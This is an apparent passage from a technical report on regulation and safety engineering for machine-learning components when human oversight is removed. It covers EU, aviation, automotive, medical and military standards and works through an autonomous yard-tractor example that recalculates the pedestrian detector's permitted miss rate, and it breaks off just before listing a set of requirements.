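The Regulation also has rules for machines that can move about and work without an operator's constant involvement. These machines must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, be able to detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely see what the machine is doing, stop it, or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

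The law therefore permits the yard tractor to run with nobody in the cab, but the depot would probably need somebody on duty who can receive the tractor's alerts and stop it. That person does not have to supervise continuously, so one person could look after several tractors.

Until the Commission adds its requirements for high-risk AI, machinery manufacturers may use suitable standards from the AI Act to show compliance. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standard on AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation. A harmonised standard is officially recognised by the EU, and manufacturers who follow it can presume that their product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Regulation's essential safety requirements still apply without one, so manufacturers will have to justify their own way of meeting them.

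### Aviation has not yet opened a route without a human

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) ranks AI systems on four levels by their relationship with the person using them. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, and at Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight. At Level 3, it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

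According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's earlier guidance split Level 3 into Level 3A, where a human supervises and can override the system when safety or security requires it, and Level 3B, where nobody can. An EASA expert told the magazine that even Level 3B would still have some human oversight, because full oversight of the design phase is a precondition at every level. This is a broader sense of "oversight" than in Article 14, which requires oversight while the system is in use.

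In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which translate the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation terms. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2, so they don't apply to an empty-cockpit system at Level 3. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on the drone site 120mAGL, the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while in operation, and AI verification tools whose results no human independently checks.

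The last exclusion matters even for software that is never used in flight. If an engineer uses a learned tool to check a wing design and another program accepts the result, that is also a chain. EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Without that check, the tool needs qualification, which means its supplier has to provide more evidence that it is dependable enough for the risk involved.

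The consultation on NPA 2025-07 ran until February 2026. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA's September list of recent work does not include that proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which explores Level 3 operations with the human user remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance, so even a final version would not by itself permit such an operation.

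A joint committee of SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE is writing a technical standard alongside these rules, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It will apply to both crewed and uncrewed aircraft but leave out human factors.

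The draft, ED-324, also applies only to functions whose failure would have "major" consequences at worst. That is grade C on aviation's scale, which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Boeing rated MCAS's hazard as "major" because it assumed that pilots would respond. If analysts can no longer assume a response, the same malfunction may receive a higher grade. A learned version of the function would then fall outside ED-324, which could leave engineers without a standard even if the model and its test results stay the same.

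The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

### Road vehicles may drive themselves if the safety case holds

The United Nations vehicle-rules forum is more open. In June 2026 it approved rules for automated driving systems, which handle every driving task while active. Manufacturers must show that such a system performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft used the phrase "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports.

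The rules exist in two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. A UN Regulation serves countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. A Global Technical Regulation, or GTR, also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides whether and how to adopt the GTR. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as almost certain that the United States will not copy the GTR into its own regulations.

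According to Sidley, the draft GTR centres on the safety case. The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and describe its operating conditions, including roads, speed limits, weather, light and other road users. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that the simulations are credible. Authorities can carry out audits or demand further tests.

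Manufacturers' duties continue after sale. They must run an audited safety management system, monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events and fit equipment that records data for investigators. These duties replace some of what an attendant did informally, especially reporting near misses.

The draft GTR sets qualitative rules, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance limits. This leaves room for new technology, but two manufacturers could defend quite different miss rates for a pedestrian detector and both claim to match a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. How well the rules work will therefore depend heavily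 on how well authorities can judge manufacturers' safety arguments. The forum's November 2026 session is due to consider guidance on interpreting the rules, including the structure of the safety case.

The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, which will be numbered 185. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the Regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose to wait. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, which was too early for this Regulation.

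The Regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and certain light vehicles. It does not apply to a tractor that stays in the yard, but the depot can still use the structure of the safety case.

### US medical law separates advice from control

In 2016, the US Congress removed some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on that recommendation. It also must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body. The mammography tools in the studies above would not qualify because they analyse medical images, even though a radiologist reads every result.

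Under 2022 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software for urgent decisions could count as a medical device even if a professional formally made the choice. The FDA, which has since revised the guidance, reasoned that a clinician who must act urgently may have no time to review the basis of a recommendation.

Closed-loop control removes human review. In an automated insulin system, a sensor measures glucose, software calculates a dose and a pump delivers it, often while the patient is asleep. The FDA regulates the controller as a medical device with special requirements for its type, and it applies separate accuracy rules to the sensors that feed such controllers. US law therefore has no general ban on systems that act without human approval, but the manufacturer loses the exemption for reviewable advice and must supply the evidence the FDA requires for automatic control.

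The three sectors differ most in what a developer can do today. A maker of insulin controllers has an established route to market, and a carmaker will soon have one in countries that apply the UN Regulation. An aircraft manufacturer with a Level 3 system has only draft guidance to discuss with EASA. The FDA can assess one controller with one kind of pump, while EASA's framework has to cover everything from maintenance software to flight controls, so these differences do not prove that insulin dosing is safer to automate than flying.

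### Choosing the technical standard

Once the law allows a system, engineers need a standard for building and assessing it. Standards for conventional safety functions, such as ISO 26262 for cars, do not cover how to show that a learned component is dependable. The standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing the TS 22440 series to fill this gap for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing the series, according to the British standards body BSI.

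The series distinguishes three uses of AI, and the yard tractor could involve all of them. If its learned detector triggers the brakes, AI is inside the safety function. If a conventional laser scanner stops the tractor whenever something comes too close, a conventional safety function protects people from the AI's mistakes. Engineers might also use AI to generate test scenes, which helps to develop or verify a safety function. The arrangement affects how much they must prove about the model, so they should decide on it before choosing their methods.

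Part 3 of TS 22440 gives worked examples. ISO/IEC listed it as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A technical specification is voluntary even after publication, and it does not give a manufacturer the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. A contract that cites TS 22440 should name the part and the draft, because later versions may differ.

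The table lists each instrument with its status in late 2026.

| Instrument | Trigger | Demand when no human intervenes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use in Annex III, or safety component of a product in Annex I, Section A | Disputed; on the permissive reading, someone must still monitor the system and be able to halt it | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
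| AI Act, Article 15 | Same as Article 14 | Resilience to errors, and control of feedback loops if the system keeps learning | Law; same dates |
| Machinery Regulation | Machinery on the EU market; outside assessment for self-evolving safety components | For autonomous mobile machines, protection of people nearby and, where relevant, a remote supervisory function | Law; applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
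| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI in aviation at Levels 1 and 2 | No route for Level 3 | Proposal; consultation over |
| EASA's third concept paper | AI in aviation, including Level 3 | Exploratory guidance for a remote or absent user | Draft guidance; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Learned component in aircraft or air traffic systems | No use above grade C, which may exclude functions that lose their human backup | Draft standard; target 31 December 2026 |
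| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving in the covered vehicle categories | Safety case, audited management system, monitoring and data recording | Awaiting adoption; objection period ends in late January 2027 |
| UN GTR on automated driving | A country's decision to adopt it | Much the same as Regulation No. 185 | Approved in June 2026; no direct effect in national law |
| US medical-device law | Software that fails the conditions for reviewable advice, including closed-loop control | Evidence and controls for the specific type of device | Law in force |
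| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI inside or around a safety function, or in its development | Methods and examples, with no legal duty | In development; Part 3 at committee-draft stage in April 2026 |

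## Classify the hazard again and set the new target

If the law lets the depot run its tractor with an empty cab, the engineers must revisit every hazard rating that relied on an attendant. A rating determines how dependable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. Many standards express it as an integrity level, a grade on a short scale. These standards account for human intervention in different ways, so removing the attendant raises the grade under only some of them. Because no grade sets how many people the detector may miss, the engineers must recalculate that figure from the tolerable accident rate.

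### How much control the software has

The US military standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), rates hazards by severity and probability but handles software separately. Engineers can rarely determine the probability that a single software function will fail, and historical data cannot supply it. They therefore combine the severity of the possible accident with one of five categories that describe how much control the software has over the hardware. A table assigns each combination a criticality index, which sets the minimum work required on the software.

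| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect an error and intervene in a planned way to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
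| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

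A catastrophic accident could kill someone or disable them completely and permanently. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal injuries keep someone off work for at least one day, and negligible ones require no time off. The standard also sets thresholds for environmental damage and financial loss.

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 omits the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further. If developers don't complete the work for index 1, the project must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The project manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. If the work for index 2,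 3 or 4 is incomplete, the recorded risk is serious, medium or low, respectively.

When semi-autonomous software becomes autonomous, its index changes only in the critical column, where it goes from 2 to 1, which adds code analysis. The tractor could kill somebody, so its detector belongs in the catastrophic column and has index 1 with or without an attendant. If software loses the full set of safeguards that made it redundant and fault-tolerant, its index goes from 2 to 1 for catastrophic accidents, from 3 to 1 for critical ones and from 4 to 3 for marginal ones.

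Removing the attendant could increase the risk tenfold without changing the software index, so an engineer who looks only at the index could overlook the increase. The index sets how much work developers must do on the software, and the standard states that its matrix is not an assessment of risk. A separate matrix assesses risk by combining the severity of the accident with its probability. In that matrix, a catastrophic hazard goes from "serious" to "high" when its probability rises from "remote" to "occasional".

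The table comes from the 2012 text. The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is now current, so engineers should check which version their contract cites. Organisations may also adapt the scheme with approval. AEDC, a US Air Force test centre, treats serious risk as high, so the difference between index 1 and index 2 matters less in practice.

### The control entity may be a machine

The definitions in *MIL-STD-882E* refer to a "control entity" and "independent safety mechanisms", and neither has to be human. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, interpret semi-autonomous software as software that leaves an external actor time to prevent the accident. That actor can be hardware, other software or a human, provided it can act without relying on the faulty software.

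ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, uses "supervisor" for a person or technical function that validates or approves a system's automated decisions. Removing the human therefore need not remove all intervention. Suppose the depot fits a laser scanner that can stop the tractor by itself, without using the camera or the detector. If the scanner has time to act when the detector misses somebody, the detector is still semi-autonomous, even though nobody is in the cab.

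A technical supervisor is not always available. ISO/IEC says one may not be feasible when decisions are highly complex or when the system has learned new behaviour. A human supervisor can also add risk. In ISO/IEC's example, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes control.

A person's presence does not guarantee a lower category either. Tran and colleagues classify three functions of a car with a driver aboard. The first slows the car to keep its distance under cruise control, and they call it semi-autonomous because the driver must watch the vehicle ahead and can brake. The second reinforces the driver's own emergency braking. It can't start without the driver, and they call it redundant. The third brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, and they call it autonomous because it is designed not to rely on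 the driver to spot the obstacle.

This last result conflicts with the analysis of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system described earlier. SMIRK's developers assumed that a driver could brake if the system missed a pedestrian, so they rated the miss as easy to control. Tran and colleagues assume that nobody steps in when a similar function misses an obstacle. Both assumptions are defensible, because emergency braking backs up a driver who should already be watching but only matters when that driver has failed to react. The second assumption is safer for a safety case, because a driver who has not braked by then is a poor backup.

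Tran and colleagues first classify every safety function as autonomous and lower the category only if the function's control structure meets a less demanding definition. A part shared by several functions takes the most autonomous of their categories. Whitford's *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (2015) sets out the evidence needed for a lower category. To call a function semi-autonomous, engineers must document how they detect each failure and which independent mechanism controls the resulting hazard. To call it redundant, they must identify the redundancies and explain how these deal with each type of failure.

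Whitford adds that severity and category may differ between failures of the same function. The tractor's detector needs separate entries for a missed person and a false alarm. The attendant could sometimes correct a miss but never had time to stop a false alarm from braking the tractor. The detector was therefore already autonomous with respect to false alarms, and removing the attendant does not change the false-alarm entry.

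### How many failures it takes to cause an accident

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) built small trees for the categories in the US standard. Because software failure probabilities are hard to establish, he assumed that the software always fails and calculated how often an accident would follow. The resulting probability shows how much protection lies outside the software.

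| Arrangement | Failures needed for an accident | Probability of an accident once the software has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Software | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous, with an operator | Software and operator | 1 in 1,000 |
| Semi-autonomous, with two independent mechanisms | Software and both mechanisms | 1 in 100 million |
| Redundant, with two independent mechanisms | Software and both mechanisms | 1 in 100 million |
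| Redundant, with three independent mechanisms | Software and all three mechanisms | 1 in a trillion |

With an attendant in the cab, the tractor hits somebody only if the detector misses the person and the attendant doesn't stop the tractor. If the cab is empty and nothing replaces the attendant, the detector's miss is enough. If an independent scanner is added, the detector and the scanner both have to fail.

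Smith's probabilities assume nominal failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for an operator and 1 in 10,000 for a hardware mechanism. The tractor's attendant fails 1 time in 10, a hundred times as often as Smith's operator. The best rate that the UK regulator HSE accepts for operators responding to alarms is ten times Smith's figure. With the attendant's rate in place of Smith's, the accident probability is also 1 in 10. Smith's rule of thumb does not settle whether a function with a result between 1 in 1,000 and 1 is autonomous or semi-autonomous, so the attendant may never have provided enough protection to justify the lower category.

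The two-mechanism arrangements in the table give the same probability but belong to different categories, so an engineer can't determine the category from the probability alone. The category also depends on the definition, including whether a control entity has to complete the command.

Smith multiplies two failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 to get 1 in 100 million, which leaves out common-cause failures. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both components, such as dirt on a shared window, they fail together about 1 time in a million, which is 100 times the probability in the fault tree.

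A larger example in the same presentation has a similar weakness. Smith modelled the accidental launch of a missile from a fictitious launcher. With all software and firmware failing, the probability of a launch was about one in a million, and he classed the software as semi-autonomous. He then reduced the software failure probability from 1 to 0.1, with the firmware still failing, and the launch probability fell by a factor of about 270,000. A single software failure would have lowered it only tenfold, so the tree must multiply several software failures together as if they were independent. If the tractor's detector and its backup used the same trained model, a tree built this way would greatly overstate the protection.

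### Controllability in cars and avoidance in industry

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how military projects can apply the car industry's functional-safety standard, because the military one gives little detail on measures matched to each level of risk. ISO 26262 also gives human intervention a more visible place. Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales:

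- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time or occur on almost every trip.
- Controllability, which SMIRK's developers also rated, runs from C0 to C3. As a guide, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can avoid the harm at C1, at least 90% at C2 and fewer than 90% at C3.

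The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. With the highest severity and exposure ratings, S3 and E4, the result is level B at C1, level C at C2 and level D at C3. An event that was level C because most drivers could avoid the harm becomes level D when they no longer can.

If all three ratings are at least 1, their numbers add up to 10 for level D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. Losing one step of controllability therefore has the same effect as gaining one step of severity or exposure. In a less common situation, rated S3 and E3, the change from C2 to C3 raises the level from B to C.

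This loss of human control adds development and testing requirements. It also tightens the standard's suggested limit on random hardware failures tenfold, from one failure per ten million hours at level C to one per 100 million at level D. That limit covers faults such as a broken memory chip, but not how often a detector with working hardware may miss a pedestrian.

Removing the driver does not always raise an event to C3. The rating also includes other people's ability to avoid harm, so the event may stay at C2 if a pedestrian can easily step away from a slow vehicle. The event may also have been C3 already with a driver aboard. The tractor's attendant illustrates this, although the tractor is not a road vehicle. If the attendant saves nine people in ten, the event just meets the 90% guide for C2, and removing the attendant raises the level. An event in which the attendant saves only half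 is already C3, so removing the attendant doubles the number of people hit without changing the level.

Industrial standards often use a risk graph, a decision tree that leads from a few questions to a required grade. One question is whether people can avoid the hazard. In ISO 13849-1, a common standard for machine controls, the other two are how severe the injury would be and how often or how long people are exposed. Each question has two possible answers. For a serious injury with infrequent exposure, the required performance level is c if people can avoid the hazard under certain conditions and d if they hardly can. With frequent exposure, the corresponding levels are d and e. To judge whether people can avoid the hazard, analysts consider whether somebody supervises the machine, how quickly the danger develops and whether people can get out of the way.

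Exposure to the yard tractor is infrequent, since one person enters its path per 100 hours. If the analyst relied on the attendant to make avoidance possible, the tractor needs level d instead of c without the attendant. Driving more slowly could keep the requirement at c, because people on foot would have more time to move.

The risk graph for process plants has a stricter test for whether a hazard is avoidable. Under the guidance in IEC 61511, analysts may treat a hazard as avoidable only if something alerts the operator that the safety system has failed and there is an independent way to shut down the plant or let everyone escape. There must also be more than an hour left, or clearly enough time for the necessary action. The tractor's attendant gets no alert and has two or three seconds. By that test, the hazard was almost impossible to avoid even while the attendant was still in the cab,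 so the analyst should have chosen the stricter grade from the start.

### Whether anyone knows how to meet the grade

A higher grade is useful only if engineers have methods for reaching it. TR 5469 therefore classifies AI along two axes, its use in the system and how well existing methods can assure its safety. The level of automation is one factor analysts should consider when choosing a usage level, but neither axis scores human control separately.

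| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system, where its function can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside such a system but cannot make automated decisions, for example when it only runs diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop the system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps to develop the system, and no automated decision is possible |
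| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

The tractor's detector is at level A1 with or without an attendant, because the brakes act on its messages either way. The classification is different if a person must approve each output. A model that only advises an operator inside a safety system would probably be at A2, and connecting its output directly to the brakes would move it to A1.

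Engineers can also lower the usage level by changing the detector's job. If the laser scanner performs the whole safety function and the detector only slows the tractor early when people are nearby, the detector is at level C. ISO/IEC's example of this level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. But the classification is valid only if the scanner meets the safety target on its own.

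The technology classes describe what engineers can demonstrate. In Class I, they can develop and review the AI with existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the task, but additional methods can provide the remaining risk reduction needed. In Class III, neither is possible, and when ISO/IEC published its report in 2024, it knew of no adequate set of properties and methods at any level from A1 to C. Existing methods suffice for all three classes only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

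Parts of the same system can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while ISO/IEC considers the deep-learning model itself more likely to fall into Class II or III. Having an attendant present doesn't change the detector's class, because it makes the detector's errors less harmful but not easier to analyse. The tractor's engineers must therefore show that their detector belongs in Class II before they rely on it at A1. In its table, ISO/IEC assumes that AI at levels A to C learns only during development, so the table doesn't cover a detector that keeps learning in the yard.

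*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) describes the same problem with the US military standard. Index 1 requires code analysis, such as tests showing that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome on its own. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on learned numbers, so tests of its code reveal little about which people it will recognise. The paper concludes that developers probably cannot complete all the required work for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic accident.

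Nagy and colleagues advise reducing the function's autonomy. Developers should first ask whether they need machine learning, then document whether a person or conventional technology can check the result. With enough redundant safeguards, a function whose failure could be catastrophic moves to category 3 and its index becomes 2, which no longer requires code analysis. But index 2 still requires design analysis, and Nagy and colleagues list as an open question what that means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network.

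Developers may also be able to change the required work. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed services' software safety authorities, allows a project to adapt the tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve. For a learned component, some of the effort could go into the training data. Nagy and colleagues suggest asking, for instance, whether corrupted input would require more training examples and whether developers could find enough realistic ones. These questions suit a neural network better than a code review does, but nobody has shown that answering them provides equivalent assurance.

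### The tractor's new target

The depot's engineers use the grades to decide how much rigour to apply. To set the number of people the detector may miss, they return to the three figures in the first safety case. The tolerable accident rate stays at one per ten million operating hours, since people in the yard have no reason to accept more risk because the cab is empty. The encounter rate stays at one per 100 hours, but the share of missed people whom nobody rescues rises from one in ten to all of them.

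permitted misses per encounter = tolerable accidents per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × share of misses not rescued)

With the attendant, the result was 1 in 10,000. Without the attendant or any replacement, it is:

1/10,000,000 ÷ (1/100 × 1) = 1/100,000

The permitted failure probability per encounter therefore falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the depot removed the attendant and kept a detector that only just met the old target, the tractor would hit somebody about once in a million operating hours, ten times the tolerable rate.

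The size of the change depends entirely on how good the attendant was.

| Share of missed people the attendant rescues | Permitted misses with the attendant | Permitted misses without | How much stricter the target becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No change |
| Half | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 times |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
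| 999 in 1,000 (Smith's assumption) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |

The target without an attendant is the same in every row because it depends only on the tolerable accident rate and the encounter rate. If people entered the tractor's path twice as often, the target would tighten to 1 in 200,000. Measuring the encounter rate again before the cab is empty is therefore more important than reducing uncertainty about the attendant.

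The table also shows what happens if the first safety case overestimated the attendant. Suppose it assumed that attendants would prevent nine in ten collisions after the detector missed someone, but they prevented only half. With a detector that missed one person in 10,000, the manned tractor would have hit somebody once in two million hours, five times the tolerable rate. Removing the attendant would then double the real risk instead of multiplying it by ten, but only because the manned tractor was already too dangerous.

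The new target of 1 in 100,000 applies to the combination of everything that now protects the person. If a scanner stops the tractor in nine of every ten encounters that the detector misses, the detector can again be allowed to miss one in 10,000. As with the attendant, the engineers must measure the scanner's success in the encounters that the detector misses, because rain or a trailer that hides somebody from the camera may also hide them from the scanner.

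## Specify how accurate the output must be and what must come with it

The tractor's target of one missed encounter in 100,000 applies to whole encounters, but the detector produces ten messages every second. The detector's developers need to know how often a message may be wrong, how many in a row may be wrong, and what else each message must contain. To find out, the engineers start with the dangerous things the tractor could do and work backwards to the errors that would cause them.

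### Which errors lead to a dangerous action

The brake controller follows fixed rules and cannot check whether a message is true, so the engineers can trace what each kind of error would cause.

| Error | What happens in the yard | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The detector reports a clear path although someone is in it, and the tractor drives on | When the error lasts until the tractor can no longer stop |
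| False | The detector reports a person who is not there, and the tractor brakes hard | At once, if another vehicle is close behind |
| Late | A correct report arrives after the last moment for braking | In short encounters, as when someone steps out from between two trailers |
| Misplaced | The detector places a person beside the path instead of in it, and the tractor drives on | When the person is near the edge of the path |
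| Stale | The controller receives an old "clear" message as if it were new | When someone has entered the path since |

An accurate output can also be dangerous. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways a learned component can bring a system into a hazardous state. They distinguish cases by whether the output is accurate and whether the component is behaving as it did when its developers validated it, and they give examples of all four combinations.

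| Behaviour | Accurate but hazardous | Hazardous because of an error |
|---|---|---|
| As in validation | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from a lane marking, but road crews have removed that marking and it is only faintly visible | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| Not seen in validation | An uncrewed aircraft banks left, as its training rewarded, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, despite good average results |

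Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent the hazards in the upper row, for example by including the relevant conditions in the training and test data. Controlling the hazards in the lower row depends more on monitors and other run-time protection. They offer the scheme as a guide to thinking, not a complete list.

The tractor can be dangerous even when its detector is accurate. On a tight corner, the trailer cuts across ground that the tractor never touches, so the detector may correctly report that nobody is in front of the tractor while the trailer's wheels approach somebody standing at the corner. More training would not help, because the mistake is in the definition of "path". The specification has to define the path as all the ground that the tractor and trailer will sweep before they can stop.

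### From wrong frames to a crash

The engineers next have to connect the error rate of a detector to the accident rate of a vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way to do this. They call one sensor input, together with the detector's output for it, a frame. For each dangerous situation they multiply three probabilities:

crash probability = probability of the situation × probability of a dangerous set of wrong frames in it × probability that those frames cause a crash

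They then add the results for all situations, plus an allowance for any that the hazard analysis overlooked.

In one worked example, a self-driving car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A detector processes ten laser scans a second and passes its results to a tracker, which drops the stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The researchers used physics and simulation to find that the car can crash if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames. Without the tracker, five would be enough, so nobody can set a sensible error limit for the detector without knowing how the system that uses its output works.

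The team tested the detector on single frames and calculated upper bounds on its miss rates from 99% confidence intervals. They then used these bounds to calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach.

| Scene | Frames tested | Share missed | Upper bound on share missed | Resulting bound on dangerous approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | About 1 in 87,000 |
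| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | About 1 in 490 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but the test contained so few of them that their upper bound is much higher. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of approaches but account for almost nine-tenths of the combined bound, which is about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Testing more crowded scenes might lower the bound more than improving the detector would.

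Salay and colleagues cautiously assume a stopped car every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous set of misses. The bound then permits one crash per 5,000 kilometres, far too many for a safety case. The real rate could be much lower.

It could also be higher, because the calculation treats the errors in different frames as independent. The team acknowledges that this assumption fails for unusual cars. If the detector misses such a car in one frame, it will probably miss it in every later frame.

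### The tractor frame by frame

In the tractor's shortest encounter, a person steps out 10 metres ahead while the tractor is moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The tractor needs 7.5 metres to stop, including the delays in processing and braking. That leaves 2.5 metres, which the tractor covers in half a second while the detector examines five frames. If the detector finds the person in any of them, the controller can stop the tractor in time.

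Suppose the detector misses a person in one frame in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all five frames is:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

This exactly meets the target. Now suppose that the detector misses one person in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because they are crouching or their coat matches the trailer behind them. The chance of missing an encounter becomes:

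1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/1,000

The tractor would then hit somebody about once in 100,000 operating hours, 100 times the tolerable rate.

This barely affects average accuracy. In 1,000 encounters of five frames each, the detector makes about 500 ordinary misses, nearly all harmless because it finds the same person in another frame. The person it never finds adds only five. That raises the share of missed frames from 10% to 10.09%, while chance alone typically shifts the result of a 10,000-frame test by about 0.3 percentage points. A faster camera would not solve the problem. If errors were independent, ten frames per encounter would reduce the risk of missing a person entirely to one in ten billion encounters, but this detector would still miss one person in 1,000.

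Measurements on traffic signs show that such errors can be far from independent. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a neural network on series of ten images taken as a car approached a sign. The network misclassified 7.89% of the images, and a majority vote over all ten was still wrong 3.69% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have failed less than once in 1,000 times. The team had artificially added effects such as rain, backlight and dirt on the lens to the photographs and kept most of them constant within a series, so the errors may be more or less strongly linked on real roads.

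The rule that one detection is enough also causes false stops. The detector sends 36,000 messages an hour. If 0.1% of them report a person who isn't there, the limit set by SMIRK's developers, the tractor brakes unnecessarily up to 36 times an hour. The controller could instead wait for two detections within five frames. If errors are independent, this would reduce false stops to about one every seven hours. But the detector would then fail in 46 encounters per 100,000 instead of one, because a single detection in five frames would no longer stop the tractor. The engineers therefore have to choose the controller's rule before they set a limit for either type of error.

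### Writing the requirement down

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a camera system that recognises stop signs. The permitted chance of missing a sign follows, much like the tractor's target, from how many signs the vehicle may miss and how many it will meet per 1,000 miles. The designers then consider how many detections the decision software needs and how far away the vehicle must start braking. The result is three requirements:

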